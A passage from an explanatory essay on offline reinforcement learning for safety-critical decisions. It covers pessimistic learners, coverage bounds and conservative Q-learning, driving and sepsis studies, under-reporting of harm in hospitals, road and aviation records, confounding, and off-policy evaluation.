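Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, showed that covering one good policy can suffice. Their method is pessimistic, which means that it values poorly recorded actions at the low end of what the data allow. With N recorded steps and S states, its expected shortfall in value against the best policy is at most about

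√(S × C / ((1 − γ)⁵ × N))

where C is the coefficient of the best policy and γ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and recorded steps that are independent draws from one distribution. Doubling C doubles the data needed, and halving the shortfall takes four times as much. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) improves the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, by replacing a factor of H⁵ under the root with H³. For a 20-step task, that cuts the data needed by a factor of 400.

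A learner can therefore learn to avoid a catastrophe from a log that doesn't contain one. If the log shows drivers braking safely in every situation that a good policy meets, a pessimistic learner can copy the braking and avoid the unrecorded swerve. This does not contradict the two-worlds proof. If the verge is firm, the best policy uses it, but the log doesn't cover that policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will match it. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in the simplest setting, a single decision, the method still competes with any policy the log does cover, which here means braking and its 10% death rate.

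The guarantee is weaker than it looks for irreversible harm. It limits the shortfall in average reward, and at a rate of 1/√N, guaranteeing a shortfall of less than one in a million would take about a trillion steps, multiplied by the other factors. When nearly all the data come from an excellent policy, the rate improves to 1/N, and the trillion becomes a million. Part of the error also comes from what the paper calls missing mass, the states for which the best action happens to be missing from the log. Rare outcomes and untried actions overlap here, because an action that people take once in a million steps can easily be absent from a log of a million steps.

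### Too many states to list

The formula contains the number of states, which is astronomically large for camera images. Researchers therefore replace the table of values with a set of candidate value functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent. They hoped that if the log had good coverage and the set contained the correct function, the amount of data needed to learn would not depend on the number of states.

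Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is false in general. They constructed a family of problems with two actions and only two candidate value functions, which include the correct value function for every policy. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for all policies. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, will fall short of the best policy on at least one of the problems by a constant fraction of the greatest possible reward. With 10¹⁸ states, an algorithm needs on the order of a million samples to avoid this, and the requirement grows without limit as states are added.

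The difficulty comes from over-coverage, meaning that the log in this construction includes states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Real logs come from people who reached the recorded states, so Foster and colleagues proved a second result for logs that real policies could produce. The amount of data needed still grows either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the length of the task.

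These are worst cases, and the proofs do not imply that roads or hospitals resemble them. A stronger condition on the candidates, called completeness, also removes the problem. It requires that updating any candidate by one step of the value equation gives another candidate in the set. Xie and colleagues explain that when completeness holds and the data cover all policies well, the amount of data a standard method needs does not depend on the number of states. Adding a single function to the set can break completeness, so a larger network is not necessarily safer.

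### How pessimism works

Suppose patients who are otherwise identical get one of two treatments. Of 400 patients who got treatment A, 320 survived. Only two patients got treatment B, and both survived. A learner that compares average survival rates will choose B, because its rate is 100% and A's is 80%.

A pessimistic learner compares lower confidence bounds. One common version subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of cases, n, increases:

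lower bound = average − √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

Here k is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that a bound is wrong. With k = 2 and δ = 0.05, A scores 0.80 − 0.07 = 0.73 and B scores 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so the learner chooses A. It would switch to B after 30 survivors in a row.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a learner that picks the action with the highest average can do badly even when the log has over 500 cases and the best action accounts for more than 90% of them, because a rarely tried action may have a high average by luck. In a sequence of decisions, the penalty for a poorly recorded state also lowers the value of actions that lead to it, so the learner tends to turn away before reaching it.

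Counting cases is impossible when no two camera images are the same. Kumar and colleagues' alternative, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty to the training of the value network. In its most common form, the penalty for each recorded state is

α × [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions]

where the sum covers all available actions and α sets the strength. The first term is close to the highest value the network gives to any action. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the values of highly rated actions that the log does not support, relative to those that people actually took. If the network values an unrecorded swerve at 5 and the recorded braking at 3, the bracket equals 2.13. Lowering the swerve to 1 reduces it to 0.13.

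This counters a weakness of ordinary training, which repeatedly picks the action with the highest estimated value and so favours whichever action it has overrated most. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in the recorded states is no higher than its true value there. Individual actions can still be overrated, and the simplest form of the proof assumes that every action occurs in every recorded state. On many benchmark tasks, the method earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods.

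The further a policy departs from the recorded mix of actions, the more conservative Q-learning undervalues it, even when the recorded mix is bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method got worse on two simulated running tasks as the share of random behaviour in the data increased.

### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can keep a learner safe even when nobody has labelled the danger. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 simulated agents, many of them with rewards deliberately set to zero, replaced with random numbers, or reversed in sign. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. On several logs, agents trained with these wrong rewards hopped better and stayed upright longer than the policy that had produced the data.

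This happens because each recording stops when the robot falls, so the log contains nothing beyond that point. A pessimistic learner gives low value to anything that leads out of the data, and the robot can stay within the data for a long time only by staying upright, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that if a log covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays within it, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states.

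They tested this by deleting every step with a safety cost from the logs of a standard benchmark and then running two ordinary offline methods on the rest. These did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, which used the full logs. Safety costs were generally low except on circling tasks, where other methods also did poorly.

This result is attractive for medicine, where nobody can ethically harm patients to produce bad examples, but it depends heavily on the log. When all the runs of a task had the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards were usually no better than imitators. They also did worse on mixed logs, which offer many ways to stay within the data without doing the task well. On a two-legged walking task, conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards largely failed, while the more reliably pessimistic methods often succeeded.

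Adding crash records to a log of safe driving puts the moments before a crash in the data, so staying within the data no longer keeps the car away from them. The crashes then need correct labels. Leaving them out doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the log includes drivers who drifted into an oncoming lane that happened to be empty, staying within the data won't keep the car out of that lane.

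### A driving test from 2025

Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, tried offline learning on a log that included collisions. They recorded imperfect driving programs in a simulator built from nuScenes drives, then trained new policies on the recordings without any further driving. To keep a policy from choosing actions whose value had been overestimated, they penalised departures from a reference path. The main version took this path from the nearest recorded human drives, while another used the paths the imperfect programs had driven, including their collisions.

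They tested the policies in the simulator on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 hazardous ones, in which another vehicle cut in, approached head-on or blocked the lane.

| Training | Collisions, hazardous scenes | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human paths | 38.2% | 66.4% | 31.8% |
| Offline learning, close to human paths | 29.9% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
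| Offline learning, close to the log | 17.9% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| Offline learning, close to human paths, with random driving in the log | 74.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% |

Offline learning with human reference paths beat imitation on all three measures. Without the penalty for departures, the collision rate in hazardous scenes rose to 87.3%, which shows how badly a system trained on a fixed log can perform when nothing restrains it. All of these collision rates would be unacceptable on a road, and with only 20 hazardous scenes, small differences mean little.

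The random driving made the data more varied, but the policy's collisions in hazardous scenes more than doubled. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that driving straight ahead looked excellent compared with so many random swerves, so the policy kept going when it should have stopped. If they are right, the log needed more examples of sensible responses to danger, which broad coverage alone doesn't provide.

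Larger penalties for crashes did not reliably help either. In a separate comparison, doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 for colliding or leaving the road cut the collision rate in hazardous scenes from 46.2% to 28.1%. Doubling it again to 20 raised the rate to 37.2%, and the share of the route completed fell from 46.5% to 34.5%.

### Where pessimism gives the wrong answer

Pessimism works best when at least one well-recorded action is safe, but in a new state there may be no such action. Rashidinejad and colleagues' method gives every unrecorded action an average of zero and the maximum penalty, so they tie and the choice between them is arbitrary. A table that starts every entry at −1, as in dead-end discovery, has the same problem. A neural network will give the actions different values, but the differences come from extrapolation. Pessimism can still help earlier by steering a car away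 from unfamiliar states, but not if a lorry sheds its load directly in front of the car. Steier recommends not deploying a policy when coverage is poor, which is good advice but doesn't help once a trip is under way.

Stopping can be dangerous, though designers often rely on it as the safe default. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent, and withholding treatment from a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing is also a decision. The policy that stayed close to the log in the Toyota test completed only 16% of its routes, yet it collided in 69.3% of ordinary scenes. A policy can therefore make very little progress and still be unsafe, although these figures don't establish that hesitation caused the collisions.

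A pessimistic learner can even prefer a well-documented disaster to an unknown alternative. Suppose a log records 200 drivers who were trapped on a level crossing with a train coming and stayed where they were. Only 40 survived, and nobody tried driving through the barrier. With the same formula as before, staying put scores 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, while driving through the barrier gets the lowest possible score, so the learner stays on the track. Most people would drive through the barrier because they know roughly what it is made of and what a train does to a car, but the learner would have to get that knowledge from outside the log.

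The log may also contain the action that avoids the crash, but only rarely. This is probably the most common of these problems, since people seldom brake as hard as they can. Suppose 500 drivers eased off behind a stopped truck and 60% of them avoided it, while 8 drivers braked fully and all avoided it. After the pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, easing off scores 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53 and full braking scores 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The learner therefore eases off and crashes 40% of the time. Three more successful emergency stops would reverse the choice, so a few recorded recoveries can help the learner more than thousands of routine drives.

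Training more often on rare moments can also help. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained conservative Q-learning on more than 100,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested the policies on 1,000 others in simulation. When every recorded moment was equally likely to be sampled, the policy collided in 16.0% of scenes. Favouring moments when the human driver did something unusual, such as braking hard or turning sharply, reduced collisions to 6.5%. Favouring moments when five simple imitation models disagreed about what to do reduced them to 5.5%, and favouring moments that hand-written rules flagged as dangerous reduced them to 8.0%.

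None of these policies had extra data, so the first one must have failed partly because it made poor use of manoeuvres already in its log. Liu and Feng's analysis predicts such a gain from concentrating on the informative examples. But repeating examples does not add evidence. Counting each of the eight emergency stops twice would also rank full braking above easing off, even if the eight drivers had merely been lucky.

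## Which accidents get recorded

An event can also be missing from the data even though people knew about it. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that the United pilots told their company, but airlines had no way of sharing such reports with each other. The crash led to the creation of the ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting scheme.

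Before a learner can use an event, somebody has to notice it, regard it as harm and report it. It then has to meet any legal threshold, and somebody has to code and publish it. Events drop out at every step, and because these losses are not random, they can change which of two treatments appears more harmful. If a database lost nine out of ten events at random, a learner would need ten times as many events, but it could still work out which treatment did more harm.

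### Noticing harm and calling it harm

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), measured how much patient harm goes unrecorded in hospitals' incident reporting systems. The office drew a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the patients' medical records for signs of possible harm. Physicians then read 420 cases in full and found 302 harm events. The office asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained these events. Hospitals replied about 293 of the events, and their systems had captured 40 of those (14%).

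Serious events were just as likely to go unreported. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four patients bleeding to death after staff gave them blood-thinning drugs.

Hospital administrators thought that staff did not consider 62% of all the events reportable, often because there was no obvious error or the harm was minor or a known side effect. Another 25% were of a type that staff normally report but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would. The administrators interviewed said they wanted reports of all harm, but none of their 34 hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

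Staff reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals train people to report it, whereas an infection develops over days. Some harm appears only after the patient has gone home, and the hospital may never find out.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), a similar study of patients discharged ten years later, found that hospitals had missed 49% of the events. In a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), the office compares this with the earlier 86% and concludes that the change suggests improvement, but the two studies differ in what they counted.

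| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780, discharged October 2008 | 770, discharged October 2018 |
| Harm events with a reply from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

The share of events captured rose from 14% to 35%. The share missed fell by more than that, because the later study put unclear cases in a separate category. The later study also counted events that hospitals found through medical record reviews or automated alerts. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring 40%. Hospitals probably detect more harm than they used to, but these figures are not evidence that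 staff report more of it.

Hospitals missed events for much the same reasons as before. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Some hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*). Harm from surgery and other procedures made up 73% of the missed events.

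Part of this is a disagreement about definitions. The inspectors counted any bad outcome of care, preventable or not (BenefitsPRO, 2025). A nurse who doesn't report a known side effect may be following her hospital's rules. But a learner choosing between treatments needs to know about side effects even when nobody was at fault.

The inspectors found all these events in the patients' medical records, which is a good reason to train on those records instead of incident reports. The sepsis studies did this and used death as the outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone deciding to file an incident report.

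### Deciding to report

People who have to report a road crash often have a reason not to. "Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported," according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It mentions that drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the institute's release, takes this estimate from a 2023 analysis by Blincoe and colleagues of American crashes in 2019. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) gives more exact figures from the same analysis: police receive no report of 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. The analysis combined police data, insurance claims and a national telephone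 survey. Some of the unreported crashes were probably too minor for the law to require a report.

The gap between recorded and actual crashes grows when more minor crashes are counted. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, collected several estimates of crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Police data give 5.9 crashed vehicles per million miles. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises this to 10.5. A separate study, which put recording equipment in a fleet used mostly for ride-hailing, found 64.9. The drivers were different, so under-reporting is not the only explanation, but many of the extra crashes must have been bumps that no driver would report.

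Companies can also fail to report crashes because they don't know about them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, the agency warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. A learner that compared the two manufacturers by number of reports would penalise the one with better monitoring.

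Voluntary aviation reports have a different bias, because people can benefit from filing them. The scheme gives limited legal protection, and the FAA acknowledges that people who broke a regulation may report to reduce their culpability, though it says this is becoming less common. Such reports would make incidents in which somebody may have broken a rule overrepresented in the database, compared with equally dangerous ones in which nobody did. The FAA says reporting also depends on whether people know about the scheme, how motivated different parts of the industry are to report, and how serious the incident seemed.

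The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Hooey gives 107,879 reports for 2019 and 65,656 for 2020, and attributes the 39% fall to reduced flying during the pandemic. Airline flight crews filed 53% of the 2020 reports and maintenance staff filed 3%, but these shares are weak evidence of whether pilots or mechanics make more dangerous mistakes.

Suppose 300 reports in a year describe an aircraft entering a runway without permission. If the reports are all accurate and describe different events, it happened at least 300 times, but the true number could be 310 or 30,000. NASA can't verify most reports, so even the minimum of 300 is uncertain. The counts also can't be used to rank hazards, because a hazard with only 100 reports may be more common than one with 300.

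### Legal thresholds

NHTSA's order originally covered any physical contact involving an automated vehicle, whereas American states typically require human drivers to report only crashes with injuries or more than about $1,000 of damage. To compare the two, Teoh and colleagues collected 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also excluded two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

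The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total. The press release calls all of these "likely police-reportable", but the researchers were confident about only half of them. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, so the judgements were reasonable but far from exact.

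The choice of threshold can reverse the comparison with human drivers. During the study, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 372 of the 736 crashes. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The middle row below is the study's main result, and the first and last rows are calculated from its counts.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
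|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it compares every scrape by a Waymo car with only the human crashes reported to police. But anyone who downloaded both databases and divided by mileage would get that result. Earlier data were also sensitive to which crashes were counted. When Kusano and colleagues excluded collisions that changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph, Waymo's crash count fell by about half.

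In June 2025, NHTSA changed which automated-vehicle crashes companies must report. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) still requires them to report any crash that leads to a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a tow, or in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must now report most other crashes only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Some crashes with less damage still count, including those in which the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or hit something. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, companies no longer have to report, for example, a crash in which another vehicle hits an automated car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequences.

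This change makes the data more comparable with police records, but it creates a false trend. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor two-car bumps a year. Another driver hits the automated car in 80 of them, and the automated car hits the other car in 20. All 100 appear in the data under the old rule, but only those 20 appear under the new one. A learner trained on both periods would infer that the fleet had become much safer in 2025 and that its cars had started to cause every minor collision, although their driving had not changed.

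The new threshold also does nothing about crashes that companies should report but don't, an omission that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised.

### Coding and publication

Even when an event is reported, the record may lack details that a learner needs. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted part or all of nearly every crash description. In the text that remained, "minor damage" could mean many things. The database recorded whether automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before a crash, but not whether it was still driving at impact, so the researchers had to look for this in the descriptions.

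Published records can repeat events as well as omit them. Of the 1,692 crash reports, 715 were updates or duplicates, often because two companies had reported the same crash. A program that treated each report as a separate crash would give more weight to crashes that were reported more than once.

In aviation, two analysts read every report and decide how much further work it deserves. According to Hooey, NASA fully processes all reports on certain subjects, including hazardous materials and drones. Those subjects are therefore probably over-represented in the public database.

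Hospitals report few harm events to anyone outside. Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured in the later study, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. They reported 5 of those, and another 7 voluntarily. Of the 266 harm events, 12 are therefore known to have reached an outside body, though the inspectors could not count confidential reports to patient safety organisations. In one case without a confirmed report, a patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. HHS OIG's reviewer concluded that the hospital should have told the state, but the hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had.

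### How missing records change the lesson

Crash records alone can make the safer action look more dangerous, as in the earlier comparison of braking and swerving. Suppose this time that 900 drivers brake behind a stopped truck and 40 of them crash, while 100 drivers swerve and 10 of them crash. Braking then appears in 80% of the crash records, although swerving is more than twice as risky.

Knowing how often people took each action would correct that error, but not one caused by uneven reporting. Suppose doctors give treatments A and B to 1,000 patients each, and each treatment harms 100 of them. Staff report 80% of the harm from A but only 40% of the harm from B, perhaps because A causes falls and B causes infections. The database then contains 80 harmed patients for A and 40 for B, so A looks twice as dangerous. In general,

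P(recorded harm | treatment) = P(harm | treatment) × P(recorded | harm, treatment)

The learner needs to estimate the first factor on the right but can observe only the product. With ten times as many patients, it would become more confident in the same wrong answer. The bias can also reverse a real difference. If B harmed 15% of patients, the database would contain 60 cases for B and 80 for A, and the learner would choose B, the more harmful treatment.

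When a log includes every patient but some harm goes unreported, the learner misses that harm and also treats the harmed patients as examples of the treatment going well.

### Catastrophes that destroy their own record

The United crew in 1974 could describe their mistake because they missed the mountain. A database of voluntary reports contains only mistakes that somebody survived, so aviation also needs accident investigators. Telephone surveys of drivers similarly leave out those who died in their crashes, and data stored on board a vehicle can be lost if the vehicle burns.

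Analysts can correct for losses like these if somebody counts the departures. Suppose an operator sends out 1,000 delivery drones and gets 990 flight logs back. An analysis of the 990 logs might find no fatal failures. But the operator knows that ten drones are missing, so the true rate of total loss could be as high as 1%. The count doesn't show what the missing drones did in their last seconds.

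A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that none has happened. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this leads people to underestimate the risk of such catastrophes, an effect they called the anthropic shadow. On their view, the absence of these catastrophes from the historical record is poor evidence of safety.

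The main objection, developed by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose the chance that humanity would have died out by now was either 90% or 10%, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Humanity is nine times as likely to have survived in the second case, so by Bayes' rule its survival raises the probability of that case from 50% to 90%. Supporters of the shadow argument would reply that observers are certain to find a clean record in either case, which leaves the probability at 50%. The two sides disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or as a background assumption. The objection seems stronger, since the chance of surviving differed between the two cases. The question hardly arises for car and hospital accidents, because other people survive to record the deaths.

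### What can be corrected

Exposure data, such as miles driven or patients treated, turn counts into rates. They solve the problem with the braking drivers but not the one with the two treatments, because we can't tell from a correct patient count which harms went unreported. Exposure data also have to cover the same conditions as the events. Teoh and colleagues matched human and Waymo mileage by city and year and left out motorways, but they could not match the time of day. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size, and among the companies in the study, only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

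Mileage would not be enough to compare braking with swerving in any case, because a learner needs to know how often drivers did each. It doesn't need a record of every drive, however. Suppose researchers take the 50 crashes above and a random tenth of the 950 drivers who did not crash. That sample would contain about 86 who braked and 9 who swerved. Comparing the odds gives

(10 × 86) / (40 × 9) ≈ 2.4

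which is close to the true ratio of crash rates, 2.25. The two are close because crashes are fairly rare even among drivers who swerve. The method assumes that the sample represents all the drivers who could have crashed, and that the chance of entering either group doesn't depend on whether a driver braked or swerved. It gives a comparison between actions but not the absolute risk of either, and it can't establish that swerving caused the extra crashes.

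An audit of a random sample measures the reporting rate. The hospital inspectors chose patients at random and searched their records, whether or not anyone had filed a report. This method assumes that reviewers find all the harm, but they can't find harm that the medical records omit. It also needs a large sample to measure the reporting rate for rare events. Reports had been filed for only 2 of the 18 most serious events, so the true reporting rate for such events could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

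An audit's results in one setting may not apply in another. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025), hospital staff reported every fall in the 2012 sample, but nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation.

Once the reporting rates are known, reweighting can correct the counts. Each recorded case counts as one divided by the probability that such a case is reported. In the two-treatment example, each report about A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 cases and each report about B as 1/0.4 = 2.5, which gives 100 harmed patients for both. Kusano and colleagues used the same idea to estimate unreported human crashes, but they had to assume that drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles report at the national rate.

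Reweighting also assumes that the reported cases resemble the unreported ones. If staff report only the worst infections, reweighting will treat the milder ones as equally bad and make the treatment look more harmful than it is. Low reporting rates make the results unstable too. With 1 of 17 catheter events reported, each report would count as 17, but the sample is so small that the right weight could be as low as 3.5 or as high as several hundred. If nobody ever reports a kind of harm, reweighting can't account for it. In the 2012 study, hospitals had captured none of the five events on a national list of especially serious ones.

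Another approach is to use only outcomes that people record reliably, such as deaths or airbag deployments. This avoids guessing at reporting rates and suits anyone concerned mainly with irreversible harm, but it leaves few cases. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' comparison were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 such crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. Waymo's driverless cars had none, but this is only weak evidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

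## Telling a harmful action from a dangerous situation

Even a log with no missing reports can make a helpful action look deadly, because people take drastic actions when things are already going badly. Drivers swerve when it is almost too late to brake, and doctors give the strongest drugs to the patients closest to death. Bad outcomes follow such actions unusually often, whether or not the actions cause them.

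Suppose an intensive care unit admits 200 patients, 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Its doctors give a drug to most of the severely ill patients and few of the others.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. Yet 33% of treated patients die, against 18% of untreated patients, because four-fifths of the treated patients were already severely ill. This is confounding, a false link between an action and an outcome that arises because something else, here severity, influences both.

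If the log includes severity, the remedy is simple. The learner works out the death rate within each group and averages the two according to the size of the groups:

P(death if everyone gets a) = Σ P(s) × P(death | a, s)

Here a is the treatment and s is the severity. The death rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% if everyone is treated and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% if nobody is, so the drug would save 7.5 patients in every hundred.

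### When nobody records severity

If the records have no column for severity, the learner has only the bottom row of the table. It will withhold the drug from everyone and predict that 18% of patients will die. Under the doctors' own decisions, 25.5% died, so the new policy appears to prevent more than a quarter of the deaths, but using it would raise the death rate to 30%.

More data would only make the estimates of 33% and 18% more precise. Pessimism doesn't help either, because the log contains plenty of treated and untreated patients.

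Information about severity can also be lost after it is recorded. A patient's full history is too unwieldy for most algorithms, so researchers compress it into a state, and the compression may discard whatever the doctor was reacting to. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested how much the choice of state matters. They sorted sepsis patients' current readings into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and learned a policy. Then they repeated the clustering from four other random starting points, keeping the patients and the learning algorithm the same. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

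Confounding can also make a useless treatment look lifesaving. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) found that its learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for sepsis patients near death. The doctors had given these drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. One explanation is that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, a decision the training data did not include.

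Suppose 100 patients have similar readings and a drug does nothing. The families of 20 patients stop treatment, and all 20 die without getting the drug. Of the other 80, 40 get the drug and 40 don't, and half of each group die. In the log, the death rate is 50% with the drug (20 of 40) and 67% without it (40 of 60).

### The pneumonia model that liked asthma

The best-known case of this problem comes from a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One method produced readable rules, and according to Caruana (2017) it learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

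Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they tended to seek help sooner and because doctors regarded them as very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care.

The rule worked as a prediction as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics that way. But the project was meant to decide who could safely be treated as an outpatient. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that a model with this rule might recommend keeping asthmatics out of hospital, which would remove the treatment that made them low-risk.

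The team had also trained neural networks, which predicted deaths more accurately. Caruana argues that they had probably learned the same thing about asthma, but nobody could see this by inspecting them. Removing the asthma effect would not have ensured that the networks were safe, since they might have contained similar patterns that the readable rules had missed. The team judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

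### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Before anyone tries a learned policy on patients, researchers use the log to estimate how well it would do. This is off-policy evaluation, and one common approach is to reweight the patients. Those whose doctors did what the new policy would have done count for more, and the others count for less or not at all. The weight of one patient is

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_β(aₜ | sₜ)

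where π is the new policy, π_β is the behaviour policy, and the product runs over every decision in that patient's stay. The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the patient's total reward.

One possible policy is to give the drug to everyone in the invented unit. The doctors treated 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, so each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each treated mild patient gets 1/0.2 = 5. Untreated patients get zero. Among the treated patients, 32 severe and 1 mild died, so the estimated death rate for all 200 patients under this policy is (32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5) / 200 = 22.5%, which is correct.

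Without severity in the log, the doctors appear to treat half of all patients at random, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate becomes 33%. The evaluation can't detect the learner's mistake because it contains the same mistake.

Unequal weights also waste data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative as the reweighted log:

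ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the policy of treating everyone, with severity recorded, the effective sample size is 200² / 625 = 64. The 200 patients provide only about as much information as 64 would if all were weighted equally, mainly because 20 mild patients have to represent 100.

The loss is far worse when treatment involves many decisions. If a policy always recommends a single treatment, a patient counts only if the doctors chose that treatment every time. If they chose it 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients would still count after 13 decisions, the average number per stay in the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used.

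Their actual figures were similar. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and their stays averaged only 3.7 four-hour intervals. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment gave only 167 patients a non-zero weight. These counts are generous, since the formula can only give the same number or a lower one. The evaluation therefore depended on a few patients with unusually short stays.

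### How withholding treatment gets a good score

Gottesman and colleagues also scored a policy of never giving sepsis patients fluid or vasopressors. One standard reweighting method ranked it above both the learned policy and the doctors' policy.

A small change to the invented unit shows why. Suppose the doctors treat all 100 severe patients, of whom 40 die, and nothing changes for the mild ones. The only patients whose treatment matches the policy of never treating anyone are the 80 untreated mild ones, of whom 8 died. Many evaluators divide by the total weight instead of the number of patients, because this makes the estimate more stable. This leaves the severe patients out of the average, so the estimated death rate for never treating is 10%, against 24.5% for the doctors. If half of the severe patients would die without the drug, as before, the true rate for never treating is 30%.

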